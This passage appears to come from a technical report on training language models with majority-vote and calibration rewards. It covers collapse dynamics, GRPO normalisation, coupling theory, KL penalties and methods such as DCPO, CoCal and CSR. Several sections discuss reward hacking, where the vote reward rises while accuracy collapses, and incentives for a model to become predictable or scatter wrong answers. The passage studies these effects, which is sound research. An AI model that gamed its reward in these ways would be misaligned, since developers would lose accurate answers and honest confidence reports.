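All these guarantees require reference answers, which majority voting, RLSC and KnowRL don't need. Damani and colleagues trained on 20,000 HotpotQA questions with such answers, and Yu and colleagues on 10,000. Grading can be unreliable even when reference answers exist. Tan and colleagues tried to remove yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions from DeepMath, partly because the reference answers often didn't match the format of the questions.

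If CSR kept its structure but used the group's most common answer as the reference, the three X rollouts in the example group would count as correct. At λ = 0.8, each would earn 1.23, while the stray answers would earn 0.80 and the two truly correct rollouts 0.69, the lowest reward in the group. Keeping λ below 1 guarantees the highest reward to whichever answer the grader marks as correct, and here that answer is wrong.

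## Majority-vote rewards over time and across many questions

In majority voting, the policy's most common answer counts as correct, and each update changes the policy's answers before the next vote. On a single question, repeated votes usually make the policy certain of the answer it already preferred, whether right or wrong. When the policy trains on many questions at once, it can also learn to give the same answer to all of them.

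### One question with two answers

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and the policy gives A with probability p. Its logit, z = ln(p/(1 − p)), is 0 at p = 0.5 and rises as the policy becomes more certain of A. Each update draws K = 3 rollouts, gives a reward of 1 to those in the majority, and multiplies each reward by the slope of the rollout's log-probability with respect to z. That slope is 1 − p for an A and −p for a B. This is REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method. Unlike GRPO, it doesn't subtract the group's average reward.

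| Vote | Probability | Update to z, averaged over the three rollouts | Probability × update |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | p³ | 1 − p | p³(1 − p) |
| AAB | 3p²(1 − p) | (2/3)(1 − p) | 2p²(1 − p)² |
| ABB | 3p(1 − p)² | −(2/3)p | −2p²(1 − p)² |
| BBB | (1 − p)³ | −p | −p(1 − p)³ |

The two kinds of split vote cancel, so the average update is

F = p³(1 − p) − p(1 − p)³ = p(1 − p)(2p − 1).

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, derives this formula and uses it to build a theory of many questions. F is positive when p is above one half and negative when it is below, so training on average moves the policy towards whichever answer was more likely at the start. The formula does not depend on which answer is correct. If A is correct and p = 0.4, A wins about 35 per cent of votes, but the average update is −0.048 and the policy moves towards always answering B. The average update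 towards A is largest at p ≈ 0.79, where F is about 0.096, and shrinks as the policy approaches certainty.

GRPO gets no signal from a unanimous group, so it learns only from split votes. Even so, Ding shows that with K = 3 its average update is exactly √2 times F. In *Co-RL*, Yang, Bian and colleagues (2026) derive the average GRPO update for any odd K of at least 3. It also changes sign only at one half, so larger groups don't change the update's direction.

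Yang and colleagues use the result to compare self-training with a scheme in which each of two models is rewarded for matching the other's majority answer. The direction of a model's update then depends on how often the other model gives each answer. If one model gives the correct answer 40 per cent of the time and the other 70 per cent, their formula with K = 3 gives an average increase of 0.19 in the first model's logit for the correct answer and an average decrease of 0.09 in the second's, so the worse model improves but the better one becomes less accurate.

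### More than two answers

*PowerFlow* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that repeatedly optimising a majority-vote reward makes the probability of the initially most probable answer converge to 1. The theorem holds for any finite number of answers, provided the initial policy gives every answer some probability and has a single most probable answer. In each round, the new policy maximises its expected majority-vote reward minus β times its KL divergence from the previous round's policy. The solution multiplies each answer's probability by exp(r̄/β), where r̄ is that answer's chance of winning the vote, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

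The more probable of two answers always has a better chance of winning the vote. This is because, for any vote in which the less probable answer gets more votes, swapping the two counts gives a more likely outcome. The more probable answer's lead therefore grows in every round. With two answers, three votes and β = 1, a policy that starts with a probability of 0.60 on one answer moves to 0.67, 0.77, 0.87 and then 0.94.

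The most probable answer does not need a majority. The policy in the earlier voting example gave the wrong answer X only three eighths of the time, but it would end up always answering X.

The theorem uses expected rewards, whereas real training uses sampled votes, which can produce a different majority when answers are nearly tied. The theorem also assumes that each round's optimization problem is solved exactly. Its KL penalty compares each policy with the previous one rather than the frozen original, so it slows the process but doesn't pull the policy back to its starting point.

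He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, state a similar theorem with a rate. They conclude that if the majority answer never changes and every update makes it more probable, the probability of all other answers shrinks by a factor of e^(−1/β) per round. This rate is a best case because it requires solving each round exactly, and they note that training takes only a single gradient step. In the two-answer example, F shrinks near certainty, so the remaining probability falls roughly in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of updates. Steady increases alone don't guarantee that a probability reaches 1, since it could level off below that.

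Experiments by He et al. support the general direction. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 mathematics problems, rewarding the model's confidence in its own tokens instead of using a vote. On 22 of the problems, the model only became more certain of its initial answer, whether right or wrong. On the other three, training changed whether its answer was correct.

### How GRPO treats dissenters

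In *JURY-RL*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute part of the collapse to GRPO's normalisation. If a share v of the responses in a group give the majority answer, each of them has an advantage of √((1 − v)/v), and each of the other responses has an advantage of −√(v/(1 − v)). As v approaches 1, the advantage of the majority responses goes to zero and the penalty on the others grows without limit. They argue that this suppresses exploration and drives the policy towards a single answer.

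| Votes in a group of eight | Advantage of a supporter | Advantage of a dissenter | Total push from each side, divided by eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 3 | +0.77 | −1.29 | 0.48 |
| 6 to 2 | +0.58 | −1.73 | 0.43 |
| 7 to 1 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 |
| 8 to 0 | 0 | – | 0 |

The last column, which is not in their analysis, shows that the total push weakens as consensus grows, because dissenting rollouts become rarer faster than the penalty on each one rises. The growing penalty doesn't mean that collapse accelerates. GRPO gives exactly the same advantages under a correctness reward when the number of correct rollouts equals the number in the majority, so majority voting differs only in which answer it reinforces.

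One result in *JURY-RL* suggests that majority-vote training is also erratic. The method passes the majority answer to a proof checker and uses a fallback reward when the check fails. In one variant, the fallback was the majority-vote reward itself, so answers that matched the majority earned 1 whether or not the check succeeded. In principle, this is identical to plain majority voting. Yet Qwen2.5-7B scored 51.4 per cent on MATH-500 with this variant and 71.0 per cent with plain majority voting. Chance or a difference in implementation is a more likely cause of the gap than the one Chen and colleagues give, the rewarding of unverified majorities, because plain majority voting rewards them too.

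### Stable with 128 questions, unstable with 512

A policy earns the full majority-vote reward on every question if it is certain of one answer to each, whatever those answers are. With N two-answer questions, there are 2^N such policies, all with the same reward. Single-question theory predicts that each question keeps its initial majority answer. It doesn't explain why a model would drift towards giving the same answer to every question, or why the number of questions would matter.

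He and colleagues found that the number of training problems strongly affects whether majority-vote training stays stable. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on random subsets of DAPO-17k, a collection of about 17,000 mathematics problems. Each run had 600 steps of 32 problems, so a model trained on 32 problems saw each one 600 times, while a model trained on 512 saw each about 37 times. Training was stable with 32 or 128 problems. With 512 or more, the majority-vote reward kept rising but stopped matching correctness, which they call reward hacking. When they ran the 32-problem and 512-problem training three times each, only the 512-problem runs collapsed, and all three did.

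Training on small sets of problems was safe even when the majority votes were wrong. He et al. selected 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was nearly always incorrect. After 100 training steps, none of the majority answers was right, but the model's accuracy on two separate competition tests had improved.

They argue that a small set causes only local overfitting, in which the model memorises answers to a few problems and otherwise changes little. After 600 steps, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. The explanation fits the results but doesn't predict where the threshold lies.

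### Questions that share parameters

Ding's model does predict a threshold. It has N two-answer questions, and the logit of question i is

zᵢ = uᵢ + sv.

The parameter uᵢ affects only question i, whereas v affects all questions alike. In a language model, v could represent a preference for a certain number or answer format. The coupling strength s (unrelated to the agreement indicators sᵢ used earlier) sets how much v moves each logit.

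Each training step uses a random batch, so a question's own parameter gets only 1/N of the updates, but v collects the updates from every question. If η is the learning rate and ⟨F⟩ is the average of F over all questions, the logits change at the rate

dzᵢ/dt = η[F(zᵢ)/N + s²⟨F⟩].

The first term makes the model more certain of its current answer to each question, and it weakens as N grows. The second term pushes all questions in the same direction and doesn't depend on N. The factor is s² because s determines both how strongly each question updates v and how strongly v then moves the question. Unlike the mean-field formula for CSR, this one uses the average exactly, since the questions interact only through a sum. It is still approximate because it leaves out the sampling noise.

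Suppose that half of the questions favour A with a logit of a and half favour B with a logit of −a. Their pushes on v cancel, so ⟨F⟩ is 0. But a small shift towards A can upset this balance:

- If a = 0.5, a shift of 0.1 changes the logits to 0.6 and −0.4. F is then 0.067 for the first half and −0.047 for the second, so the average is positive and the shift grows.
- If a = 2, the same shift changes the logits to 2.1 and −1.9. F is then 0.076 and −0.084, so the average is negative and the shift shrinks.

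The boundary is at a logit of ln(2 + √3), or about 1.32, where F stops rising with z. A shift shared across questions therefore grows while their answer probabilities are between about 0.21 and 0.79, and shrinks when they are outside that range.

### The critical number of questions

Each question leaves this unstable window as it becomes more certain, so the outcome depends on whether the shift gets large enough before then. A shift w grows at the rate ηs²F′(a)w, where F′ is the slope of F, while a grows at the rate ηF(a)/N. Dividing the first by the second gives

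d(ln w)/da = s²N F′(a)/F(a).

Integrating from the initial logit a to the edge of the window shows that ln w increases by s²NG, where

G = ln(0.096/F(a)).

More questions slow down the local sharpening and give the shift more time to grow. If sampling noise creates an initial shift of size δ, called the seed, and collapse requires a shift of about 1, the critical number of questions is

N_c ≈ ln(1/δ)/(s²G).

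For s² = 0.01, δ = 0.01 and an initial logit of 0.5, G is 0.51 and N_c is about 900. The table shows how far the seed would grow for different numbers of questions.

| Number of questions | Growth factor | Shift at the edge of the window |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1.2 | 0.012 |
| 128 | 1.9 | 0.019 |
| 512 | 14 | 0.14 |
| 900 | 102 | 1.0 |

He and colleagues' threshold lies somewhere between 128 and 512, so the formula gives the right order of magnitude. This is weak evidence because nobody has measured s or δ in their model, and doubling s from 0.1 to 0.2 with the same seed would lower N_c to about 220. The theory also predicts earlier collapse in less confident models, since more of their questions start inside the window. This prediction supports the theory better, because He and colleagues saw the pattern when they compared base models with versions that had already had supervised training.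 Llama-3.1-8B, for example, failed by step 40, while its fine-tuned version improved at first and collapsed later.

### Simulations

Ding simulated the model with real votes and batches. At the start, equal numbers of questions favoured each answer, and 80 per cent of the majority answers were correct. With s = 0.1 and an initial logit of 0.5, the estimated number of questions at which half the runs collapse was 536. With fewer questions, accuracy stayed near 80 per cent. With many more, every question ended up with the same answer, so the majority-vote reward rose to 0.999 while accuracy fell to 50 per cent.

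The formula's value of 900 is too high partly because a shift smaller than 1 is enough to change the minority's answers. Solving the noise-free equations numerically with a seed of 0.01 gives about 700. Ding estimates that the noise in the simulations is equivalent to a seed of about 0.02, which accounts for most of the remaining difference.

The simulations agreed well with the predicted effects of the other settings.

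| What Ding varied | Change in the critical number |
|---|---|
| Coupling strength s, from 0.035 to 0.28 | 5,750 to 60 |
| Initial logit, from 0.15 to 1.1 | 189 to 8,740 |
| Questions per batch, from 8 to 128 | 355 to 765 |
| GRPO group size, from 3 to 16 | 548 to 1,557 |

Near the threshold, runs with identical settings could end differently because the simulator sampled different answers. When all questions started outside the window, no answers changed, even in runs ten times as long. But a mostly confident set could still collapse, as happened with 30 per cent of questions at a logit of 0.3 and the rest at 2, though only when the set had about 14,700 questions.

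These results are for plain gradient descent, but most language-model training uses Adam, which rescales each parameter's update. With s = 0.2, the critical number was about 900 with Adam and about 100 with plain gradient descent. With Adam, it still fell in proportion to 1/s².

Coupling between questions can also protect against collapse. If becoming more certain about one question makes the model more certain of its current answers to the others, all the questions leave the window sooner. Ding added this as a second coupling to the simulations with s = 0.1. When its strength was at least 0.05, no run with up to 32,768 questions collapsed.

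### A small Transformer

Ding then tested the theory on a two-layer Transformer, a small version of the type of network behind language models. The network sees six digits and must decide whether the first three have a larger sum than the last three. It first trained briefly with correct answers, reaching 82 to 92 per cent accuracy, and then with majority votes alone.

As in the experiments by He and colleagues, collapse became more common with more questions. For one network, it occurred in none of six runs with 16 questions and in all six with 512 or more. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes the network less certain, also made collapse more common.

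The most convincing test removed the shared direction, which moves all answers together. Ding ran the network on each input and on a copy with the two halves swapped, and used the difference between the outputs as the logit, so anything that raised both outputs equally canceled. This version never collapsed in 168 runs. Ding then restored a shared direction by adding an adjustable output bias. Once the bias's influence at least matched a question's effect on its own logit, 335 of 336 runs collapsed. The shared direction therefore causes collapse in this network.

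The theory was much less successful at predicting which runs would collapse. Ding measured the couplings in each network before the majority-vote training and used them in the simulator to estimate the probability of collapse. The average estimate was 46 per cent, but 71 per cent of the 924 runs collapsed. The estimated and observed collapse rates were on the same side of one half for 71 per cent of the combinations of network setting and number of questions. Always predicting that a majority of runs would collapse would have been right for 73 per cent. In 43 combinations most runs collapsed despite a prediction of stability, and the opposite happened once.

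The estimates were poorly calibrated but discriminated well, with an AUROC of 0.87. However, much of this discrimination came from separating out the networks without a shared direction, which never collapsed. One confident network had a G of almost zero, so its shared shift should hardly have grown, but it collapsed in 17 of 42 runs.

Part of the problem is that the couplings change during training. In one network, the protective coupling fell from 0.42 to 0.07 times a question's own influence within one pass through the data. The couplings changed much less in the confident network, so something else must explain its collapses. Ding did not test a pretrained language model, and the threshold that He and colleagues observed is still explained only in outline.

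### A bonus for balanced answers

If a shared shift causes the collapse, a reward that opposes the shift should prevent it. Ding adds a marginal-entropy bonus, which depends on the average probability of answer A in a batch, p̄. The bonus is a weight multiplied by

−p̄ ln p̄ − (1 − p̄) ln(1 − p̄),

which is highest when p̄ is one half. If the questions are evenly divided between A and B, the bonus has no effect and each question can still become certain of its answer. If a common shift moves p̄ away from one half, the bonus pushes it back. The weight required to stop the shift from growing is F′(a)/(4[p(1 − p)]²), which is never more than one half.

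In the simulations, a weight of one half or more prevented collapse with up to 8,192 questions, and accuracy stayed at 78 per cent when the initial logit was 0.5. A weight of one quarter prevented collapse with 512 questions but not with 8,192.

The bonus also balanced the Transformer's answers. Seven of eight runs collapsed without it, and none of 24 did when the bonus had a weight of one half or more. But accuracy still fell to about 50 per cent, the same as guessing. The networks gave both answers about equally often and with high confidence, in a pattern that had little to do with the sums.

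This happened because a real network has many shared directions. Some push one group of questions towards A and another towards B, which leaves p̄ unchanged, so the bonus doesn't counteract them. Once the bonus suppressed the uniform shift, the strongest of these directions dominated instead. The bonus also pushes the model towards wrong answers when the right answers are unbalanced, for example when "yes" is right for 90 per cent of the questions.

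Ding concludes that a complete remedy would have to suppress every shared direction that doesn't match the model's current answers. Even then, each question would only return to the single-question dynamics, in which the model becomes certain of the majority answer even if it is wrong.

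## What penalties and separated training signals can prevent

Ding's marginal-entropy bonus works across questions. Within a single question, a protection can act on the answers, on the confidence the model reports, or on the path through which a calibration reward influences the answers. Blocking that path is the most direct remedy, but CSR has no separate path to block.

### Holding the answers near a reference model

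A question with two answers, A and B, shows how much GRPO's KL penalty can prevent when the reward for each answer is its own probability, as in RLSC. The derivation below was worked out for this report, not taken from a published source.

Let p be the probability of A, and suppose the reference model gives each answer a probability of 1/2. A rewards-minus-penalty optimum multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales. Since the rewards are p and 1 − p, training can settle only where

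ln(p/(1 − p)) = (2p − 1)/β.

With m = 2p − 1, which is 0 for an even split and 1 for certainty about A, this becomes

m = tanh(m/(2β)).

An even split always solves the equation, but it is stable only when β is at least 1/2. For small m, the right-hand side is about m/(2β). If β is below 1/2, this exceeds m, so a slight lead for A grows until the two sides of the equation are equal again at a larger m.

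| β | Final p if the reference gives A 0.5 | Final p if the reference gives A 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| 0.4 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| 0.2 | 0.993 | 0.995 |
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.99997 |

The last column shows that an initial preference grows even at β = 1. (The first column assumes that chance gives A a slight lead.)

The penalty is weak because it is bounded. Dropping B altogether gives a KL divergence of ln 2, or 0.69, so at β = 0.1 the penalty is at most 0.07, while the average reward rises from 0.5 to 1. Yu and colleagues used β = 0.1 in the first version of CSR and 0.01 in the revision, both far below the threshold. A penalty this small may slow the drift towards certainty, but it hardly changes the final policy.

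These figures apply when each answer is credited only with its own reward. If training followed the full gradient of RLSC's objective, which also includes the effect of p on the rewards, the push would double and the threshold would be β = 1.

GRPO's normalisation weakens the penalty further. Dividing the rewards by their standard deviation σ affects the balance like multiplying β by σ. Near an even split, σ is tiny because the two answers receive almost the same reward. With groups of eight, and ignoring GRPO's cap on updates, the threshold rises from 0.5 to about 1.85. At β = 0.5, p now ends at 0.995.

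The penalty is no better at stopping answers from scattering. Suppose a reference model is right half the time, never repeats a wrong answer, and trains on CSR's calibration reward alone, without normalisation. A correct answer earns the current accuracy, a, and a wrong one earns 1. Training settles where ln(a/(1 − a)) = −(1 − a)/β. At β = 0.1, accuracy falls to about 0.00005.

An entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for varied answers, has the same effect as the KL penalty on the even two-answer question, because there the divergence is ln 2 minus the entropy. The two differ on open-ended questions, where the bonus would resist convergence on one answer but would add to CSR's reward for scattering wrong answers.

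### Keeping the reported number away from 0 and 1

A penalty can instead discourage extreme reports. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained language-model agents on text games and a simulated web shop. At each step the agent chose an action and stated its confidence that the whole episode would succeed. The reward combined a Brier score, a small bonus for following the output format, and a spread term,

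w × 4c(1 − c),

where w is a weight. The term is 0 at c = 0 and c = 1 and reaches its maximum at c = 1/2. Hathidara added it to stop the calibration reward from pushing every report to one end of the scale.

It does so by making honesty suboptimal. If the outcome has probability p, setting the derivative of the expected reward to zero gives a best report of

c = (p + 2w)/(1 + 4w).

At p = 0.9 and w = 0.1, the best report is 0.79. Every report's distance from one half shrinks by a factor of 1 + 4w. Anyone who knows w can undo this distortion, at least if the model has learned the best report exactly.

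The term cannot remove the preference for extreme agreement. For a fixed report, it adds the same amount whatever the outcome, so the expected score is still a straight line in p and the best attainable score is still convex. With the Brier score it works out as

(p + 2w)²/(1 + 4w) − p.

This is equally high at p = 0 and p = 1, and lower at p = 1/2 by 0.25/(1 + 4w). The incentive to become predictable therefore shrinks by the same factor that compresses the reports.

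| Spread weight w | Best report at p = 0.9 | Gain from moving p from 1/2 to 0 or 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.79 | 0.18 |
| 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.05 |

As w grows, the gain approaches zero only because the report approaches one half for every question.

Hathidara also tried a dispersion term, w × min(1, 4(c − c̄)²), where c̄ is the average confidence in the group. It pays for reports that differ from this average. Below its cap, and with c̄ held fixed, the best report is

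c = c̄ + (p − c̄)/(1 − 4w),

provided w is less than 1/4 and the result lies between 0 and 1. At w = 0.1 the term magnifies differences from the group average by two thirds. If that average is 0.7, an agent with a success probability of 0.8 does best to report 0.87. The spread term makes reports too timid, whereas the dispersion term makes them too bold.

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained on its own episodes in ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks. Both extra terms had a weight of 0.1.

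| Training | Average confidence | ECE | AUROC, first three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.475 | 0.419 | 0.689 |
| Format reward only | 0.474 | 0.429 | 0.708 |
| Brier + spread | 0.161 | 0.115 | 0.761 |
| Brier + dispersion | 0.085 | 0.054 | 0.790 |

The untrained agent completed about 20 per cent of episodes, but only 5.7 per cent of its steps belonged to successful ones because failed episodes last longer. At that rate, the formula for the spread term predicts an average report of 0.18, close to the 0.161 in the table. For the first three steps, however, it predicts about 0.29, while the agent averaged 0.19. The bias towards one half may therefore explain some of the higher ECE with the spread term, but the agent evidently had not learned the best report at every stage of an episode.

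Episode success stayed between 19 and 20 per cent in all four rows, so the agent didn't fail on purpose to become predictable. There is no particular reason to credit the spread term for this, because the reward for success was large enough to outweigh the Brier score, and no live run used the Brier score without a spread or dispersion term. The KL penalty contributed even less. In the run with the spread term, the divergence from the reference model rose from 0.002 to 0.32, which at Hathidara's β of 0.001 gives a penalty of only 0.0003.

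Hathidara also compared spread weights on recorded episodes, replacing the Brier score with a reward for ranking successes above failures. On WebShop, the simulated shop, AUROC fell from 0.746 at the lowest weight to 0.675 at 0.1 and 0.556 at the highest. Over the same range, the share of reports between 0.2 and 0.8 rose from 64 to 93 per cent. Raising the weight thus kept more reports away from the ends of the scale but made them clearly worse at separating successes from failures.

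That loss isn't a general finding. A similar sweep on ALFWorld showed no clear loss, and on a separate set of WebShop episodes the ranking reward did better with the spread term (0.795) than without it (0.728). With a Brier score, the best confidence to report still rises with p, so in theory the term shouldn't affect ranking.

### Separating the signals for answers and confidence

Neither extra term changes which tokens the calibration reward reinforces. In ordinary GRPO, one advantage applies to the whole rollout, so an answer gains probability whenever the confidence attached to it scores well. Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO), which Ma and colleagues introduced in March 2026, prevents this.

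In DCPO, the model writes its reasoning and answer, then a delimiter, then a confidence score. DCPO computes two rewards for each rollout and normalises each separately within the group. A mask then applies the correctness advantage only to the tokens before the delimiter and the confidence advantage only to those after it. When the model correctly assigns a confidence of 0 to a wrong answer, training makes that confidence more likely after that answer without making the answer itself more likely.

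DCPO's target is correctness, not agreement. The confidence reward is −|c − t|, with

t = μ × (accuracy of the group) + (1 − μ) × (correctness of this rollout),

where μ lies between 0 and 1. The group's accuracy is a steadier target than a single right-or-wrong label, while the rollout's own correctness helps the model tell its good answers from its bad ones.

Ma and colleagues prove that separate training leads to honest confidence under a strictly proper scoring rule, but the absolute difference isn't one. Suppose the model is right 70 per cent of the time, can't tell which of its answers are right, and trains with μ = 1/2. The target is then 0.85 for a right answer and 0.35 for a wrong one. The model minimises the average absolute difference by reporting the median target, 0.85, rather than its accuracy, 0.70. Squaring the difference would fix this without affecting the mask.

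In the main experiment, Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems, using groups of eight. The table gives averages over five benchmarks, with ECE computed from stated confidence.

| Training | Accuracy, per cent | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4 | 0.435 |
| GRPO, correctness only | 57.4 | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5 | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8 | 0.128 |
| DCPO without separate signals | 57.3 | 0.258 |

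Removing the separation lowered accuracy by 3.5 points and doubled the ECE. On AIME 2024, a difficult competition test, accuracy was 32.8 per cent with RLCR and 41.6 per cent with DCPO. On three programming benchmarks, DCPO matched GRPO's average accuracy (0.515 against 0.514) and lowered the average ECE from 0.287 to 0.175.

Ma and colleagues attribute the benefit of separating the signals to a conflict between the accuracy and calibration gradients. If an overconfident model's more confident answers are more often right, changing its answers to lower its average confidence also lowers its accuracy. But their proof holds fixed the accuracy that confidence is supposed to match, and an overconfident model can also close the gap by becoming more accurate. If the loss is the squared gap between average confidence and accuracy, accounting for this reverses the result, and the two gradients never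 oppose each other. The experiments are better evidence for separating the signals than this proof is.

The same mask would work if the target were agreement. In RLMF, for example, it could limit the faithfulness reward to the confidence tokens. The model would learn to report how much its answers agree, and the reward would no longer give it an incentive to change those answers. But CSR has no confidence tokens. Its confidence consists of the answers, so masking the answer tokens would leave the calibration reward with nothing to train.

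Even with a mask, both signals update the same network. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* that this still lets confidence training interfere with the answers. Their method, CoCal, trains the policy with ordinary GRPO and trains a separate four-layer network to predict correctness. The small network takes the policy's internal activations for each rollout as input, and no gradient from its squared-error loss reaches the policy.

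On the same five benchmarks, also with Qwen3-8B, Ni and colleagues found that DCPO's accuracy was 5.0 points below CoCal's and RLCR's was 9.9 points below. CoCal doesn't alter the GRPO policy, so DCPO's lower accuracy contradicts the finding that DCPO preserves GRPO's accuracy. CoCal's ECE was 0.096, compared with 0.139 for DCPO and 0.105 for RLCR.

Shared parameters may not be the whole explanation. In Ni and colleagues' tests, just asking the GRPO-trained model to state its confidence lowered its accuracy by 0.8 points on the MATH-500 benchmark, 4.3 on AIME 2024 and 1.7 on AIME 2025. DCPO has to prompt the model for a confidence score, but CoCal doesn't. Ma and colleagues likewise measured 60.4 per cent accuracy for GRPO when the prompt didn't request confidence, 3.0 points more than in the table. DCPO's accuracy is about the same as that figure, not better.

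Interference through shared parameters is a side effect rather than an incentive. It can damage the answers, but nothing steers it towards extreme agreement. CoCal avoids this interference, but it requires access to the model's activations and doesn't improve the model's own stated confidence.

### Fixing the target before training

Another way to remove the incentive to change answers is to measure agreement once, in a frozen model, and train reported confidence to match the recorded rates. The model can match a recorded rate of 0.6 exactly by reporting 0.6, so changing its answers would not increase its reward.

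The drawback is that the record goes out of date if the answers change for some other reason. When Llama misattributed the line about vulgarity to George Carlin, each rollout that named him had an agreement rate of 9/15, or 0.6, before correctness training and 1 afterwards. A confidence fitted to the old answers would still be 0.6. (For a wrong answer, the outdated number happens to be the better one.)

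Hathidara's training on recorded episodes is a related case that uses success rather than agreement as the label. The untrained agent played each game once, and the outcome became the label for every step. The trained model never acted in the games, so it could not affect the labels. The AUROC of its confidence rose from 0.517 to 0.681 on ALFWorld, from 0.578 to 0.722 on TextWorld, another text game, and from 0.462 to 0.850 on WebShop. Much of this reflects the position of a step in its episode. A predictor that used only the step number and output length scored 0.787, 0.855 and 0.799. Controlling for both lowered the trained confidence's scores to 0.626, 0.677 and 0.811, so some real foresight remained. But these scores describe confidence in the untrained agent's behaviour, not in what the trained model would do.

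Fitting the confidence network after answer training has finished avoids outdated targets. One baseline in Ni and colleagues' study samples new rollouts from the final GRPO policy and fits a confidence network to their correctness. The labels then describe the policy that people will use, and because that policy is fixed, it can no longer change them. This approach requires a second round of sampling, and CoCal still gave better confidence estimates. Ni and colleagues attribute CoCal's advantage to the mistakes made early in training, which become scarce once the model has improved.

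No experiment here compares a frozen agreement target with a moving one with everything else held fixed. Ma and colleagues come closest with a version of DCPO that trains confidence on data the current policy did not generate. Its accuracy was 56.3 per cent and its ECE 0.223, both worse than standard DCPO. But its confidence target was correctness rather than agreement, so it gives only indirect evidence about the harm from outdated agreement rates.

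### CSR compared with a fixed penalty

Yu and colleagues prove in their revised appendix that CSR's calibration reward is not generally equivalent to a regulariser with a fixed weight. A regulariser is a term that developers add to a training objective to keep the policy from taking some undesirable form, and the calibration reward resembles one because CSR rewards answers directly.

The difference lies in the order of two operations. CSR adds the correctness and calibration rewards and then normalises the sum. A separate regulariser would normalise the correctness reward alone and add the calibration term afterwards. Let g_R and g_C be the policy gradients from the two rewards, each measured from its group average. The updates then point in the directions

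(g_R + λg_C)/σ_CSR and g_R/σ_R + γg_C,

where σ_CSR is the standard deviation of the combined reward, σ_R that of the correctness reward, and γ the regulariser's weight. Unless g_R and g_C happen to lie along the same line, the two directions match only if

γ = λ/σ_R.

No fixed γ satisfies this for every group, because σ_R depends on how many rollouts are correct. At λ = 1, a group of eight rollouts requires γ = 2 if four are correct and γ = 3.0 if one is correct. Even when the directions match, the updates differ in size by a factor of σ_CSR/σ_R, which changes how much each group counts in a batch. The proof does not account for GRPO's cap on updates, which would add another mismatch.

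The difference matters most when every rollout is wrong. Suppose two of eight wrong answers share a meaning and the other six each mean something different. The normalised calibration reward is 6/7 for the matching pair and 1 for the rest. CSR's normalisation turns this small gap into advantages of −1.73 and +0.58, whatever the value of λ. A fixed regulariser with γ = 2 would contribute only −0.21 and +0.07. It would still push the model toward more varied wrong answers, but about one eighth as strongly.

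## Training experiments with and without the correctness reward

In any group with both correct and wrong rollouts, CSR's calibration reward is lower for the correct ones, so training on it alone should destroy accuracy. Yu and colleagues ran this calibration-only training alongside their main experiments.

### Removing one reward at a time

The experiments trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 HotpotQA questions, with eight rollouts per question. The prompts left out the dataset's passages, so the model had to answer from memory. The three runs differed only in the reward.

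| Reward | Accuracy | AUROC of derived confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.19 | 0.71 |
| Correctness only | 0.31 | 0.81 |
| Calibration only | about 0.03 | 0.84 to 0.99 |
| Both (CSR) | 0.27 | 0.91 |

With the calibration reward alone, accuracy collapsed within 2,000 questions (500 updates) despite the KL penalty. AUROC swung widely, but even its lowest value was higher than with correctness training.

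Accuracy may not have fallen to zero because a group of eight correct rollouts gives no learning signal, which would protect the questions that the model always got right. That would also explain the high AUROC, since rollouts would agree on the few remaining right answers and disagree on the other questions. The swings could be noise. If the test used the same 1,000 questions as the main comparison, only about 30 answers would be right, and an AUROC of 0.9 would have a standard error of roughly 0.04.

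This is good evidence that the reward causes the collapse, because nothing else differed between the runs. It does not show how large λ must be for the collapse to begin. Training on calibration alone is equivalent to an infinite λ, while CSR's schedule never goes above 1.2, and no run used a value in between.

The question about vulgarity and lyrics illustrates the effect of the combined reward. After correctness training, the Llama model named George Carlin every time. After CSR training, it named him in five of sixteen rollouts and gave ten other wrong names in the rest, including Aldous Huxley and Lillian Hellman. Its derived confidence was 0.113, low enough to warn the user that the answer was unreliable. But the model became less confident by giving a wider range of wrong answers, and it still never gave the correct one, Justice Harlan.

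### Three model families and four datasets

For their main comparison, Yu and colleagues trained Llama, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct on the same HotpotQA questions. They tested each model on HotpotQA and on three datasets it had not trained on: TriviaQA, MS MARCO and NQ-Open. The last two draw on real search queries. Besides RLCR, they included Rewarding Doubt, an earlier method that scores stated confidence with a logarithmic rule. The table gives averages over the four datasets.

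| Training | Llama ECE | Llama AUROC | Qwen ECE | Qwen AUROC | Mistral ECE | Mistral AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.173 | 0.747 | 0.259 | 0.788 | 0.201 | 0.743 |
| Correctness only | 0.186 | 0.767 | 0.258 | 0.782 | 0.206 | 0.748 |
| Rewarding Doubt | 0.197 | 0.777 | 0.122 | 0.760 | 0.133 | 0.802 |
| RLCR | 0.163 | 0.702 | 0.199 | 0.703 | 0.184 | 0.675 |
| CSR | 0.108 | 0.834 | 0.111 | 0.868 | 0.130 | 0.805 |

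CSR has the best average on both measures for every model, although its lead over Rewarding Doubt on Mistral is negligible. On HotpotQA itself, Rewarding Doubt gave Mistral an AUROC of 0.907, compared with 0.871 for CSR.

The comparison with correctness training is the most informative, because both methods use derived confidence and the same number of rollouts. The comparison with RLCR is less fair, because Yu and colleagues trained RLCR with the HotpotQA passages in the prompt but withheld them in this test. When they supplied the passages, the ECE of Qwen's stated confidence on HotpotQA fell from 0.237 to 0.124. That is still about four times the 0.03 that Damani and colleagues reported for their own RLCR model, which they trained on twice as many questions.

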